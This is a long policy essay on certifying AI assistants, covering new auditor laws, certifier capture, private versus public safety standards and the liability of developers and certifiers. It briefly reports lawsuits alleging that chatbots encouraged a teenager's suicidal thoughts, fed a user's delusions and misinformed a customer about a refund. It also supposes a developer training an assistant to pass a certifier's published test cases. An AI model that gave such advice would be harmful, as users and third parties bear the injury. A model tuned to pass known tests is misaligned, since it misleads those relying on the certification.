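Governor Newsom signed AB 1405, which creates a registry of AI auditors, on the same day as SB 813. From 1 January 2029, only registered auditors may check the controls or systems a company needs to comply with state law, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). If the state can remove an auditor from the registry for dishonest work, L will rise, because the auditor would lose every client for such audits at once. The threat will have little effect unless someone finds the dishonest work.

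OpenAI supported both laws, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because they might add to a patchwork of different rules. Stigler's theory is a reason to be suspicious of OpenAI's support, but companies can support sensible rules too, so that support is weak evidence either way.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a more ambitious plan. AI companies would pay fees into a common fund, and a federal clearinghouse would accredit auditors and assign them to audits. This would reproduce two parts of the Gujarat experiment, because a developer couldn't choose its auditor or decide how much to pay.

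The fees would be opt-in, however, and this is a serious weakness because a developer that disliked its auditor could leave the whole scheme. The clearinghouse would then be under pressure to be lenient, since it would need to keep developers in to fund its work. In Gujarat, a factory that failed to submit an audit risked closure, although about 30% still did not submit one. A clearinghouse would be much stronger if Congress made the fees compulsory for developers above a certain size.

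The Federation of American Scientists prefers private auditors partly because it thinks recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent of politics. But a federal clearinghouse that assigned auditors would have the same problem. An administration that wanted to help or punish a developer could try to influence which auditor the developer got. Random assignment would make that harder, as long as the clearinghouse published its method.

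### What reduced capture and what moved it

| Design feature | Effect on the incentive | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Unannounced re-tests of a random sample | Raises p | Fewer false passes in Gujarat, as part of the package |
| Random assignment and central payment | Lowers s | Fewer false passes in Gujarat, as part of the package |
| A test that is hard to rig | Makes a false pass harder to give | Rivals had almost no effect on newer cars in New York |
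| More certifiers for the client to choose from | Raises s and may lower L | More leniency in New York and in corporate credit ratings |
| Licences and rotation on paper | Raise L only if someone finds the false pass | Widespread false reports in Gujarat's old system |
| Industry fees paid to a public agency | Keep s near zero | Influence moved to the FDA's deadlines |
| Delegation to the manufacturer's employees | Gives each employee a job to lose | The conflict moved inside Boeing |

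Random re-testing is the most promising feature for AI, although the Gujarat experiment can't separate its effect from those of the other features. It doesn't require the government to take over certification or find new funding for every audit. It also makes penalties credible, since a certifier has little reason to fear losing its licence if nobody repeats its tests.

The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have allowed similar checks on IVOs. Connecticut could add re-tests to the agreements it signs with IVOs. It might keep a secret set of chest pain cases, run them on a random fifth of the assistants that IVOs had verified, and publish any large differences. Developers would still choose and pay their verifiers, but the state would have a good chance of catching a lenient one within the year.

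## Are private standards weaker or stricter than public rules?

Re-testing can catch a verifier that misapplies its own test, but not one that correctly applies an easy test. Private standards have a mixed record on strictness. Almost all table saws meet a private safety standard, yet thousands of Americans lose fingers on them each year. Crash tests funded by insurers, however, have been harder to pass than the government's.

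### How makers choose a certifier

A tough certifier is less likely to approve a product, but its approval is worth more to buyers. Lerner and Tirole (2006), in *A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations*, analyse how makers weigh one against the other. Chiao, Lerner and Tirole (2005), in *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations*, give a compact version, in which the benefit to a buyer is

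U = a + b + c

where:

- a is what everyone already knows about the product's quality;
- b is hidden quality, which only the certifier can discover;
- c is any concession the maker offers, such as a lower price.

The maker picks a certifier and a concession. The certifier learns b and decides whether to endorse the product. Some certifiers care more than others about the maker's profit, and buyers know which ones do. Buyers purchase the product only if the endorsement leads them to expect U to be at least zero.

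Suppose b is equally likely to be anything from −10 to +10. A start-up with a poor reputation sells a medical assistant for which a is −6. Buyers will use it only if the products that pass have an average b of at least 6, so the certifier has to reject every product with b below 2, which is 60% of them. If the start-up offers a concession worth 2, the certifier needs to reject 40%. A better-known developer, for which a is −2, can use a certifier that rejects 20%.

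The model therefore predicts strict standards for products that buyers distrust and lenient ones for products they already like. Developers of popular assistants have the least need for a strict seal. Even a seal that buyers trust may be only strict enough for the average buyer to break even. The better-known developer could pass with a b of −5, which would leave its customers worse off.

Chiao and colleagues tested the theory on nearly 60 bodies that set technical standards, where the usual concession is a promise to license patents on reasonable terms. Bodies that favoured technology owners demanded fewer concessions, as the theory predicts. The pattern was weaker where a body had few rivals, probably because it could dictate terms. Connecticut's limit of five IVOs could give them similar power. But this evidence concerns patents and may not apply to AI, because safety tests are much harder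 to interpret than licensing terms.

The assumption that buyers know how strict each certifier is looks doubtful for AI advice. If users treat all seals alike, a stricter certifier raises the risk of failure without benefiting the developer, so the developer should pick the most lenient one. Lerner and Tirole also conclude that regulation cannot improve on private choices for mildly attractive products. That is a serious argument against regulation when buyers are well informed, but people asking an AI about chest pain are not well informed about certifiers.

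### Why a seal may show only a pass

A certifier also decides how much to publish of what it learns. Alessandro Lizzeri's *Information revelation and certification intermediaries* (1999) shows that a monopoly certifier may do best by revealing only whether a product meets some minimal standard.

A private certifier can earn more by telling buyers less. In an invented example, assistants are worth anything from $0 to $100 to a buyer, spread evenly, and buyers assume that one without a seal is worth nothing. If the certifier publishes exact scores, a developer will pay for certification only if the fee is below its assistant's worth. The most profitable fee is $50, which half the developers will pay, so the certifier earns an average of $25 per developer. If the certifier instead gives every assistant the same bare pass, buyers learn nothing about which are better and will pay $50, the average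 worth, for any of them. Every developer will then pay a fee of almost $50 to keep its assistant from looking worthless, so the certifier earns nearly twice as much.

Lizzeri also shows that competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure when they report honestly and compete to inform buyers. In the New York emissions tests, competition instead made garages more lenient, as their customers were car owners who wanted a pass.

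*Coarse Grades* points out that in the United States, the voluntary ENERGY STAR label shows only that an appliance has met a standard, while the compulsory EnergyGuide label gives its energy use and expected running cost. Pass/fail certifiers such as UL typically keep exact results confidential. The paper defends pass/fail grades because makers of middling products may not volunteer for an exact score. A law requiring the label removes that problem.

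Certifiers rarely name the products that fail. In *Fear of Rejection?*, Farhi, Lerner and Tirole (2013) attribute this partly to applicants' fear of stigma. Secrecy encourages makers to apply, but it also lets makers that fail one test quietly try another certifier.

### Table saws

The user of a table saw pushes wood into a blade that sticks up through a flat surface. Since 2004, Americans have been able to buy saws that detect when a finger touches the blade and stop the blade almost at once. The Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Safety Standard Addressing Blade-Contact Injuries on Table Saws* (2023) reports that in tests of two brands, the blade cut no more than 2.8 mm into a probe standing in for a finger.

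UL's voluntary standard has never required this technology. In 2015 and 2016 UL held votes on proposals to limit the cut to 4 mm, roughly the depth at which a wound becomes hard to treat. The commission's staff supported both proposals, and both failed. UL itself believed the technology would reduce injuries, but it could only publish a test that manufacturers were free to ignore.

From January 2010 the standard did require a better blade guard, but users could remove it. In accident data from the manufacturers' trade group, more than half of the people injured on saws with the new guard had removed it. Emergency departments treated an estimated 30,100 blade injuries in 2010 and 30,000 in 2021, with no significant trend in between.

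Since 1981, US law has made it harder for the Consumer Product Safety Commission to step in. The commission must rely on a voluntary standard if compliance would "eliminate or adequately reduce the risk of injury" (OpenJurist, *15 USC 2056*) and most companies are likely to comply. To issue its own rule, it must find that the voluntary standard fails one of those tests, that the rule's benefits bear a reasonable relationship to its costs, and that no less burdensome rule would do. GAO's *Consumer Product Safety Commission* (2012), a report by Congress's audit office, found that the commission barred its staff from voting on private standards and that nobody routinely tracked compliance with them.

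The commission could still regulate saws despite its duty to defer, because it could cite 12 years of injuries under the new guard standard. It proposed a limit of 3.5 mm in 2017 and again in 2023, when it estimated net benefits of $1.28 billion to $2.32 billion a year. But it withdrew the proposal in September 2025 (Federal Register, 2025).

The strongest argument against the rule was that patents could give one company power over the whole market. The inventors who had asked for the rule were associated with SawStop, which sold the technology, and in 2017 SawStop got a trade order that kept Bosch's competing saw out of the country. The Power Tool Institute's *Facts About CPSC's Proposed Table Saw Rule* argues that remaining patents could still obstruct other manufacturers. The FTC objected to the rule on competition grounds shortly before the withdrawal, as Woodworking Network's *Consumer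 group blasts FTC for 'undermining table saw safety standards'* reports. Such market power would have been a real drawback, but some of the patents had already expired, and injuries were continuing at about 30,000 a year.

The proposed public rule was much stricter than the private standard, but it never protected anyone because it never took effect.

### Responsible Care and ISO 14001

The American chemical industry's trade association created the Responsible Care programme in 1989, five years after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members had to adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices. Each company set its own pollution targets and graded its own progress.

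King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), studied 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each plant's emissions by toxicity and compared the result with the level expected for its size and sector. Members of the self-regulation programme polluted more than expected. In the simpler statistical models, they also improved more slowly than non-members. That difference was not significant after controlling for fixed differences between firms, but no model showed a benefit from membership. The industry as a whole cut its weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so members could truthfully advertise progress that the programme had not caused. The association had not expelled anyone for failing to follow the codes.

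Companies that find it hard to cut pollution may be the most likely to join, which would make the programme look worse than it was. In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger corrected for this by using facts about a firm's other plants to predict whether it would join. They still found no reduction in pollution compared with similar plants outside the programme.

The programme may have done more to prevent accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), Finger and Gamper-Rabindran estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a fall of 69%. A different method gave only 0.66, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. Companies may have taken the safety codes more seriously because an explosion wrecks their own plant, whereas neighbours bear most of the harm from pollution.

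An outside auditor does not necessarily fix a weak standard. Responsible Care made third-party certification compulsory in 2005, but *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities. Accidents are rare, so the study could have missed a modest improvement.

The results for ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, are more encouraging. Like Responsible Care, it sets no limit on emissions, but a company needs an outside audit to get a certificate. Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash compared more than 3,000 American facilities in *Covenants with Weak Swords* (2005). Certified facilities reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones did, even after the researchers accounted for past pollution, past violations and the choice to seek certification.

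ISO/IEC 42001 applies the same type of management standard to AI. Potoski and Prakash's result suggests that such a certificate could improve an assistant's answers even though it sets no limit on bad ones. But all the facilities in their study also faced inspectors and legal limits under the Clean Air Act. A developer of a general-purpose assistant faces no comparable legal limit on dangerous medical advice.

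### Crash tests and kosher food

American car insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which rates cars by crashing them. The main federal frontal test used a barrier as wide as the car. In 1995 the institute began crashing cars so that only 40% of the front hit the barrier, which concentrates the force on a smaller part of the structure. In 2012 it added a test in which 25% of the front hits, as when a car clips a tree. Only three of the first 11 luxury and near-luxury cars tested this way earned one of the top two ratings, although all of them were legal to sell.

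Carmakers cannot shop for a better rating, because the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety chooses which cars to rate and publishes the bad ratings too. It is funded by auto insurers, which pay claims when people are hurt. Federal standards apply to every new car, so a carmaker that ignores the institute still has to meet a minimum.

Manufacturers redesigned their cars to pass the 25% test, but sometimes only on the side the institute struck, which was originally the driver's. In 2016 the institute tested the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had earned its top rating, and only one did well enough to earn it again. An AI developer could similarly train its assistant on the symptoms in a certifier's published test and leave it poor at recognising others.

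Kosher certification is a closer parallel to advice, because people can't taste whether food is kosher. Timothy Lytton's *Kosher* (2013) recounts how fraud and racketeering plagued the American kosher meat trade in the early twentieth century. Independent certification agencies later made the system reliable, and Lytton considers it more reliable than much government food regulation.

Lytton argues that kosher certification agencies have reasons to watch one another. A biscuit supervised by one agency may contain flavouring certified by another, so the first agency's reputation depends partly on the second's work. Religiously observant customers also look for mistakes and complain about them. Religious Jews make up only about 8% of the more than 12 million Americans who buy food because it is kosher, but their scrutiny keeps standards up for everyone else.

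A strict standard can include irrelevant requirements. The Orthodox Union, for example, refused to certify a restaurant because of its name. Kosher agencies start from religious law that they did not write, and many of their staff believe in it. AI certifiers have no shared rulebook, and few users know enough medicine to act as the demanding minority. Doctors and hospitals could do so for products they buy, but they don't choose the assistant on a patient's phone.

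### How long standards take

| Route | Example | Started | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal rule | Table saws | Petition in April 2003 | Proposal withdrawn in September 2025 |
| Federal rule | Off-road vehicles that overturn or collide | October 2009 | Proposal withdrawn in September 2025 |
| Consensus standard | EU AI Act | Request in 2023 | First standard gained legal effect in October 2026 |
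| UL's own requirements | Hoverboards | Fires in December 2015 | Published in early 2016 |

The two federal examples are failures, so they exaggerate how long a typical rule takes. Congress can also speed up rulemaking by telling the Consumer Product Safety Commission to make a private standard mandatory, as it did in 2008 for toys and baby products. UL was quick partly because it can publish an outline without first getting manufacturers, consumer groups and officials to agree. This also lets a single organisation decide how strict the requirements are.

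The AI Act relies on consensus standards to fill in its rules for high-risk systems. In 2023, the Commission asked two private bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write these standards. They were due in August 2025 but slipped to 2026, Euronews (2025) reported. In his newsletter, Adam Leon Smith attributes the delay partly to the difficulty of getting a very large and diverse committee to agree and to the lack of existing international standards for some of the act's requirements.

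In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC agreed on emergency measures. A small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts, aiming to have the standards available by the last quarter of 2026 (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). A small group can work faster, but outsiders then have less chance to notice a weak requirement. In November 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the process more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

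The first standard to gain legal effect was EN 18286, on quality management for high-risk AI. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reports that the Commission announced on 19 October 2026 that the EU's Official Journal had listed it. Once a standard is listed, regulators presume that a company following it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that officials first check whether a standard accurately reflects the act. They can therefore reject a weak standard before it gains legal effect, whereas the American commission had to prove that the table saw standard was inadequate before replacing it.

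EN 18286 covers how a company manages quality. Like ISO/IEC 42001, it will not set a limit on how many heart attacks an assistant may miss.

### Who decides how many dangerous answers are too many?

At present the developer usually decides how strict its private standard is. It sets its own targets under ISO/IEC 42001, and in Connecticut it may be able to pick the IVO with the easiest targets. If users can't tell the seals apart, the developer has little reason to pay for the improvements a stricter seal would require.

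A common limit would not entirely solve the problem, because an assistant can still pass by luck. Suppose every IVO uses 100 cases and allows two misses. An assistant that misses 5% of emergencies in the long run still has about a 12% chance of passing. If its developer can try five IVOs, each with its own cases, the chance of passing at least once rises to about 47%, and the public might never hear about the failures. With 1,000 cases and a limit of 20 misses, the same assistant would almost never pass. A standard for AI advice therefore has to set the number of cases as well as the pass mark, and certifiers should have to report failed attempts to one another, much as European notified bodies must report withdrawn applications.

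Car insurers lose money when a crash test is too easy, and observant customers abandon a careless kosher agency. Neither pressure is strong on certifiers of consumer AI assistants, so a public authority would probably have to stop them from competing by allowing more dangerous answers. A legislature or agency could do this directly by setting a limit. The limit would also determine how many needless hospital trips to accept for each emergency caught, but the history of table saw regulation suggests that setting it could take many years.

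Compulsory disclosure would probably be quicker than setting a limit, because officials would not have to agree on what the limit should be. Certifiers could test every assistant on the same large set of secret cases and publish the results, much as the EnergyGuide label shows an appliance's energy use. The results would have to include needless referrals as well as missed emergencies.

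## What does a seal change in court?

A published error rate might help people choose an assistant, but it would not compensate anyone harmed by its advice. Suppose the person with tightness in the chest waits until morning, as the assistant advised, survives with a damaged heart and sues the developer. If the assistant carried a seal for medical advice, the developer will want to tell the jury. The patient may also want to sue the certifier for approving an assistant that missed a heart attack. Courts have dealt with similar arguments for decades, in cases about tugboats, shoes and fire extinguishers.

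### Meeting a standard is evidence of care

In most American injury suits, the patient has to show that the developer was careless or that its product was defective. Evidence that the product met a recognised standard helps the developer on both points but doesn't settle either. The classic case is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), in which two tugs lost their coal barges in a storm because they had no working radios and missed the weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand held the owners liable, reasoning that a whole industry "may have unduly lagged" in adopting a useful device.

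The *Restatement of Torts*, a summary of American law that judges often follow, treats government safety rules similarly. A product that breaks an applicable rule is defective, but one that complies may still be defective. A private seal can hardly count for more than compliance with government rules. A developer could show the jury that its assistant had recognised 98 of 100 heart attacks in a certifier's test, and the patient's lawyer could reply that the developer had known about this error for months.

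A standard can also help the patient. In 2025 a Georgia court ruled against Mark Walters, a radio host who had sued OpenAI because ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that someone had accused him of embezzlement. One of the court's reasons was that Walters had not shown what a careful developer would have done differently. OpenAI's expert had testified that the company led the industry in reducing errors. A demanding seal would give future plaintiffs a standard to measure a developer against. California's SB 813 limits this use, because failing to meet one of its standards does not by itself create liability.

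### When federal approval blocks a lawsuit

Congress can give government approval much more force than that. Under a 1976 law, states may not impose requirements on a medical device that are "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. A jury verdict can count as a state requirement, because the jury is telling the manufacturer that a design the FDA accepted was not good enough.

Whether the law blocks a suit depends on how closely the FDA reviewed the device. Lora Lohr needed emergency surgery when her pacemaker failed. The FDA had cleared it through 510(k), the route for devices that resemble one already on sale. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court let her sue because the agency had checked for resemblance and had not required a particular design. The Court noted that the FDA spent an average of 20 hours on a 510(k) review and 1,200 hours on a premarket approval.

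*Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) had the opposite result. A balloon catheter had burst in Charles Riegel's artery, and this device did have premarket approval. The court held by eight votes to one that the approval blocked his claims about its design and labelling. Patients can still sue a manufacturer that broke the FDA's requirements. A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, the court allowed a suit over the warnings on an approved drug, partly because Congress had put no similar ban in the drug law. Strict review therefore blocks a suit only if Congress has said, or clearly implied, that it should.

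No general-purpose assistant has premarket approval, so *Riegel* protects none of the developers. The main federal AI proposals of summer 2026 would still have let a patient bring an ordinary negligence claim over bad advice. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the July version of the FRONTIER Act preserved generally applicable state laws. Its forerunner, the Great American AI Act, expressly left common law remedies in place.

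### Suits over what chatbots tell people

A seal can matter only if the patient has a claim that the court will hear, and claims based on information have often been weak. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, ate poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that the ideas in a book are not a product and that the publisher had no duty to check them.

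Developers of chatbots may not get the same treatment. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its companion chatbots, killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her case proceed. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. Character.AI agreed to settle in January 2026, so a jury never tested the distinction. The distinction would be awkward to apply to a chatbot that missed a heart attack, because the dangerous advice is both an idea and the result of how the developer trained the model.

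In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a simpler case, a Canadian tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation because its chatbot had wrongly told a grieving customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The tribunal awarded him C$650.88 in damages. Air Canada had suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. California has barred a version of that argument. Under a law that the California Senate Judiciary Committee analysed as a bill, a defendant can't escape liability by saying that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

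The suits against OpenAI involve much greater losses. In August 2025 the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued over his suicide, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thoughts. OpenAI denied responsibility. That December the estate of Suzanne Adams, a Connecticut woman killed by her son, alleged that ChatGPT had fed his delusions about her. No seal could have warned Adams, because she was a third party and not the one using the chatbot.

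Members of Congress have proposed making such claims easier. The AI LEAD Act would classify AI systems as products and make developers liable when a lack of reasonable care causes harm, according to Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025). A year later, Representative Trahan proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, as Wu (2026) reported in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. If either passed, developers would face a greater risk of lawsuits and have more reason to want a seal that helped in court.

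### Can the patient sue the certifier?

Zayda Hanberry slipped on her kitchen floor in a new pair of shoes. She sued the Hearst Corporation, whose magazine *Good Housekeeping* had let the shoes' advertiser use its seal, alleging that Hearst had tested the shoes carelessly or not at all. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a California appeals court allowed her to sue for negligent misrepresentation. It refused to hold Hearst to the stricter rule for manufacturers, who may have to pay for a defect even if they were careful.

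UL faced a similar claim in *Hempstead v. General Fire Extinguisher* (1967), which arose from an extinguisher that exploded. UL had approved the design, and a federal court in Delaware refused to dismiss the case against it before trial. Claims like this rest on a rule that someone who takes on a safety check for another party may owe care to the people it is meant to protect. The injured person usually has to show one of the following:

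- the careless check increased the danger;
- the certifier had taken over a duty that its client owed to the injured person;
- the injured person, or the client, relied on the check.

A patient who chose an assistant because of its seal has a plausible claim based on reliance. If a poisoner got advice from the same assistant, the victim never saw the seal but could argue that the developer relied on the certifier's check when it released the model. The victim would first have to persuade the court that the check was meant to protect strangers.

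*Hanberry* and *Hempstead* only allowed claims to continue, so they do not show that certifiers often lose. But a body that writes a standard can lose. In *Snyder v. American Association of Blood Banks* (1996), a man caught HIV from a transfusion in 1984, when the association's standards did not require a blood test that might have screened out infected donors. New Jersey's highest court upheld a verdict that put 30% of the blame on the association. An AI certifier that writes its own standard and does its own testing could face claims both as a certifier and as a standard writer.

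Proving that the certifier was careless would still be hard, because even an assistant that passed an honestly run test will miss some heart attacks. The patient would need evidence about the test itself, such as a failed run that the certifier ignored.

### Two countries, one set of audits

Europe has had much more litigation because TÜV Rheinland certified PIP breast implants without noticing that they contained industrial silicone. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, sought €40,000 from the firm. In February 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Schmitt* that, under the law of the time, notified bodies such as TÜV Rheinland had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine a manufacturer's business records. But once they had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements, they had to take all the steps necessary to find out. The court also said that notified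 bodies exist to protect patients, but it left each country to decide when a careless one must pay damages.

Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim that June because there was no evidence that TÜV Rheinland had grounds for suspicion. In another PIP case in 2020, the court held that a notified body could in principle owe patients damages, and sent the case back to a lower court.

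French courts were more willing to hold TÜV Rheinland liable, though their rulings conflicted. A commercial court in Toulon held the company liable in 2013. An appeals court reversed that decision in 2015, but France's highest civil court threw out the reversal in 2018, and the Paris appeals court found the company negligent in 2021. In a separate case in 2017, the Toulon court ordered TÜV Rheinland to pay €60 million to about 20,000 women.

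Although the certifier had carried out a single set of audits, whether a patient could recover damages depended largely on where she sued. The courts also took more than a decade to decide, which weakens liability as a check on certifiers, because the managers who approved a cheap audit may have left long before anyone has to pay damages. The 2017 regulation should make some cases simpler, since a notified body that skips a compulsory surprise visit has broken a specific rule.

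### SB 813's shrinking shield

The first version of a California bill would have given certified AI developers legal protection close to that in *Riegel*, without any government review of the product. Under that version, described in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), private bodies designated by the attorney general would have certified AI models. Certification would have been a complete defence to claims for injury or property damage, except for intentional misconduct. The bill did not limit the defence to the risks the certifier had examined.

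The bill would also have protected businesses that used a certified model. The committee gave the hypothetical example of a company that notices serious problems in certified self-driving software but puts the cars on the road anyway, and one of them kills a pedestrian. The victim's family could not have sued the company or the developer. Fathom, the bill's sponsor, hoped to become one of the certifiers, so it stood to gain if the certificates were valuable.

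Both the California Chamber of Commerce and trial lawyers were opposed. The Consumer Attorneys of California argued that courts could already consider a company's compliance with good standards, and that injured people should not lose their rights when the standards were poor. Its members have a financial interest in lawsuits, but *The T.J. Hooper* supports their legal argument.

The committee replaced the defence with a rebuttable presumption that a certified developer had taken due care. The presumption offered a limited benefit, because a patient suing for negligence already has to produce evidence of carelessness, and the same evidence could have overcome it. It was later dropped too. In Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025), Fathom's co-founder Andrew Freedman said that the next version would change the type of legal protection. The July summary in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy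 and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) lists no protection for certified developers. The enacted law has one sentence on the subject.

| Provision, strongest first | What verification does for the developer | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| SB 813, March 2025 | Defeats injury and property claims | Does not cover intentional misconduct |
| SB 813, May 2025 | Creates a presumption of reasonable care | The patient can overcome it with evidence |
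| SB 813, as enacted | Makes the audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case | The court decides how much it counts |
| Connecticut pilot | Lets the developer show its verification to the court | Private injury or property suits only, and only for the verified risk |

The enacted sentence in SB 813, which GovBuddy reproduces, refers to the fact that "an audit has been performed" but does not require the developer to have passed. A patient could therefore try to use a bad audit against the developer. That is fair, but a cautious developer might decide it is safer not to hire an auditor.

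Connecticut's rule is narrower. If an IVO verified only how an assistant handles chest pain, the developer could not use that verification in a suit over dangerous advice about medicines. It also could not use the verification against the attorney general or a state agency. The rule does not apply to a developer that acts recklessly, misleads the IVO about something important or fails to make a correction the IVO requires. The last condition is the most useful because it gives the developer a reason to keep fixing faults after the product has the seal.

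The clause for reckless developers is drafted a little carelessly, because it cancels the whole rule for them, including the ban on using verification against the state. Read literally, it might let a reckless developer show its seal to a court in a case brought by the attorney general. The legislature is very unlikely to have meant that, and a court would probably not read the clause that way.

### Immunity for federal verifiers

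The strongest protection proposed in Congress was for the verifiers. Zweifel-Keegan notes in *A view from DC* that the June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act required audits of large developers and shielded the IVOs that conducted them from liability for claims of loss from any AI model they had audited.

The July text of *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), published by Rep. Lori Trahan's office, narrowed the shield to losses from catastrophic risks but left the IVO with very little liability for those losses. Someone who lost only property could not sue the IVO. Someone who suffered serious injury, or the family of someone who died, would have to prove wilful misconduct by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard than in most civil cases. An IVO that had followed the bill's requirements and the government's guidance could not be guilty of wilful misconduct as a matter of law. Plaintiffs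 also could not demand the IVO's internal documents, where evidence of misconduct would normally be, until the IVO had had a chance to get the case dismissed.

There is a reasonable case for giving IVOs some protection from liability. An IVO might earn a few million dollars from a developer whose model could cause billions in damage, and few organisations would take the work if one mistake could bankrupt them. But an IVO that owed victims nothing for its carelessness would be accountable only to the official who licensed it. A cap on damages would have addressed the fear of bankruptcy while keeping careless IVOs liable for some of the harm.

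The immunity would not have covered ordinary bad advice. If an IVO had also tested an assistant's answers about chest pain, a patient could still have tried to bring a claim like the one in *Hempstead*.

### Would a shield make assistants safer?

Supporters of safe harbours say that liability discourages useful products, and the best evidence comes from medical implants. In 1990 Vitek went bankrupt after its jaw implants failed. Patients sued DuPont, which had supplied a few cents' worth of material for each implant. DuPont usually won, but the cases were expensive, and DuPont and other suppliers stopped selling materials for permanent implants. Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo, in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022), found that patents for other implants then fell by 36% compared with patents for other medical devices. In 1998 Congress protected suppliers of implant materials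 from most of these suits.

That is a large effect, but patents measure invention rather than safety. The 1998 law also protected suppliers that had little control over the finished implant, while leaving the manufacturers liable. An AI developer is in the manufacturer's position because it trains the model and can change it. In an earlier study, Galasso and Luo found that limits on doctors' liability were associated with fewer medical device patents, probably because doctors who feared lawsuits had been willing to pay for safer equipment. So less liability can also reduce innovation that prevents injuries.

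Evidence on safety comes mostly from medicine. *Defensive Medicine* (2019), by Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber, compares American soldiers on active duty, who can't sue over negligent care in military hospitals, with their families, who can. Immunity reduced spending on hospital stays by about 5%, with no measurable harm to patients. This is a fair reason to doubt that every lawsuit prevents an injury. But military doctors see their patients and can lose their licences, whereas an AI developer may never learn what happened to the person it advised.

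Allen Kachalia and colleagues (2014) came closer to testing a seal. They reviewed 266 malpractice claims from Oregon and asked what would have happened if a safe harbour had protected doctors who followed accepted guidelines from being sued. They concluded that the main benefit might be safer care rather than lower payments, because doctors would follow the guidelines more often. But the safe harbour was hypothetical, and the guidelines specified care for particular conditions. A management standard such as ISO/IEC 42001 would give an AI developer far less specific directions.

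The Senate committee's main objection to the original SB 813 was that it would encourage a "check-the-box" approach, in which developers do only what the certificate requires. How much this happens depends on the strength of the shield. Suppose a certified developer discovers that its assistant gives dangerous advice about mixing two medicines. A fix would cost $2 million and prevent injuries for which courts would otherwise award $5 million.

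- With no shield, the fix saves the developer $3 million overall.
- If the seal reduces patients' chances of winning by 30%, the expected damages fall to $3.5 million, and the fix is still worth making.
- Under a complete shield the developer owes nothing either way, so it has no legal reason to spend the $2 million.

These figures assume that every injured patient sues. If only one in five does, a developer without a seal expects to pay $1 million in damages, so it has no financial reason to make the $2 million fix. This case may be more realistic, because harm from advice is hard to trace. A shield would then do less damage than its critics fear, but only because the threat of lawsuits was already too weak to protect patients.

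Supporters of a shield argue that developers won't volunteer for an expensive audit without a reward. The Reason Foundation's *California’s Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* favours limited protection for developers that make a documented effort to meet independent standards, because this would make their legal position more predictable and avoid heavier regulation. It also warns against giving private certifiers coercive power, citing a 2024 federal appeals court ruling that FINRA, the private body that oversees American stockbrokers, had expelled a firm without enough government supervision.

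Developers need a reward for joining only because the schemes are voluntary, and the enacted laws in California and Connecticut may offer too little to attract many of them. A coalition of California advocacy groups told the Senate committee that it would be better to regulate AI developers directly, like the makers of other products that can do substantial harm. Illinois already requires audits for the largest developers, so it doesn't need to limit patients' right to sue to get them to participate. The Institute for Security and Technology also sees liability without a "blanket safe harbor" as the way to give a developer's other duties consequences.

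If a legislature wants a voluntary scheme, Connecticut's limits are a better starting point than California's original shield. The legislature could strengthen the reward for verification by making it count as a presumption of care, but only for the risk that the IVO tested, and only while the developer reports and fixes the faults it finds. A developer that knew about the problem with the two medicines and did nothing would lose that presumption if the patient sued.

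## Can a seal fit a product whose uses are not fixed in advance?

A presumption of care limited to the risk an IVO tested is useful only if a court can tell where that risk begins and ends. This is easy for a clock radio but hard for a general-purpose assistant, because users decide what the assistant is for. A seal for such a product needs a defined use, a test that resembles that use, a product that stays the same after the test, and users who understand what the mark covers.

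### Homework, medicine and tax

Suppose three members of a family use the same assistant in one evening. A teenager wants help with a quadratic equation, her father asks how much liquid paracetamol to give a feverish toddler, and her mother asks whether she can claim a tax deduction for a home office.

Each answer can go wrong in a different way. A correct solution may be poor homework help, because a pupil who copies it learns little. A safe dose depends on the child and the strength of the medicine. British pharmacies sell children's paracetamol in strengths of 120 mg and 250 mg per 5 ml, so a volume meant for the weaker liquid is about a double dose of the stronger one. The tax answer depends on the country and how the mother earns her living. Under US federal law, self-employed people can often deduct a home office, but employees generally can't.

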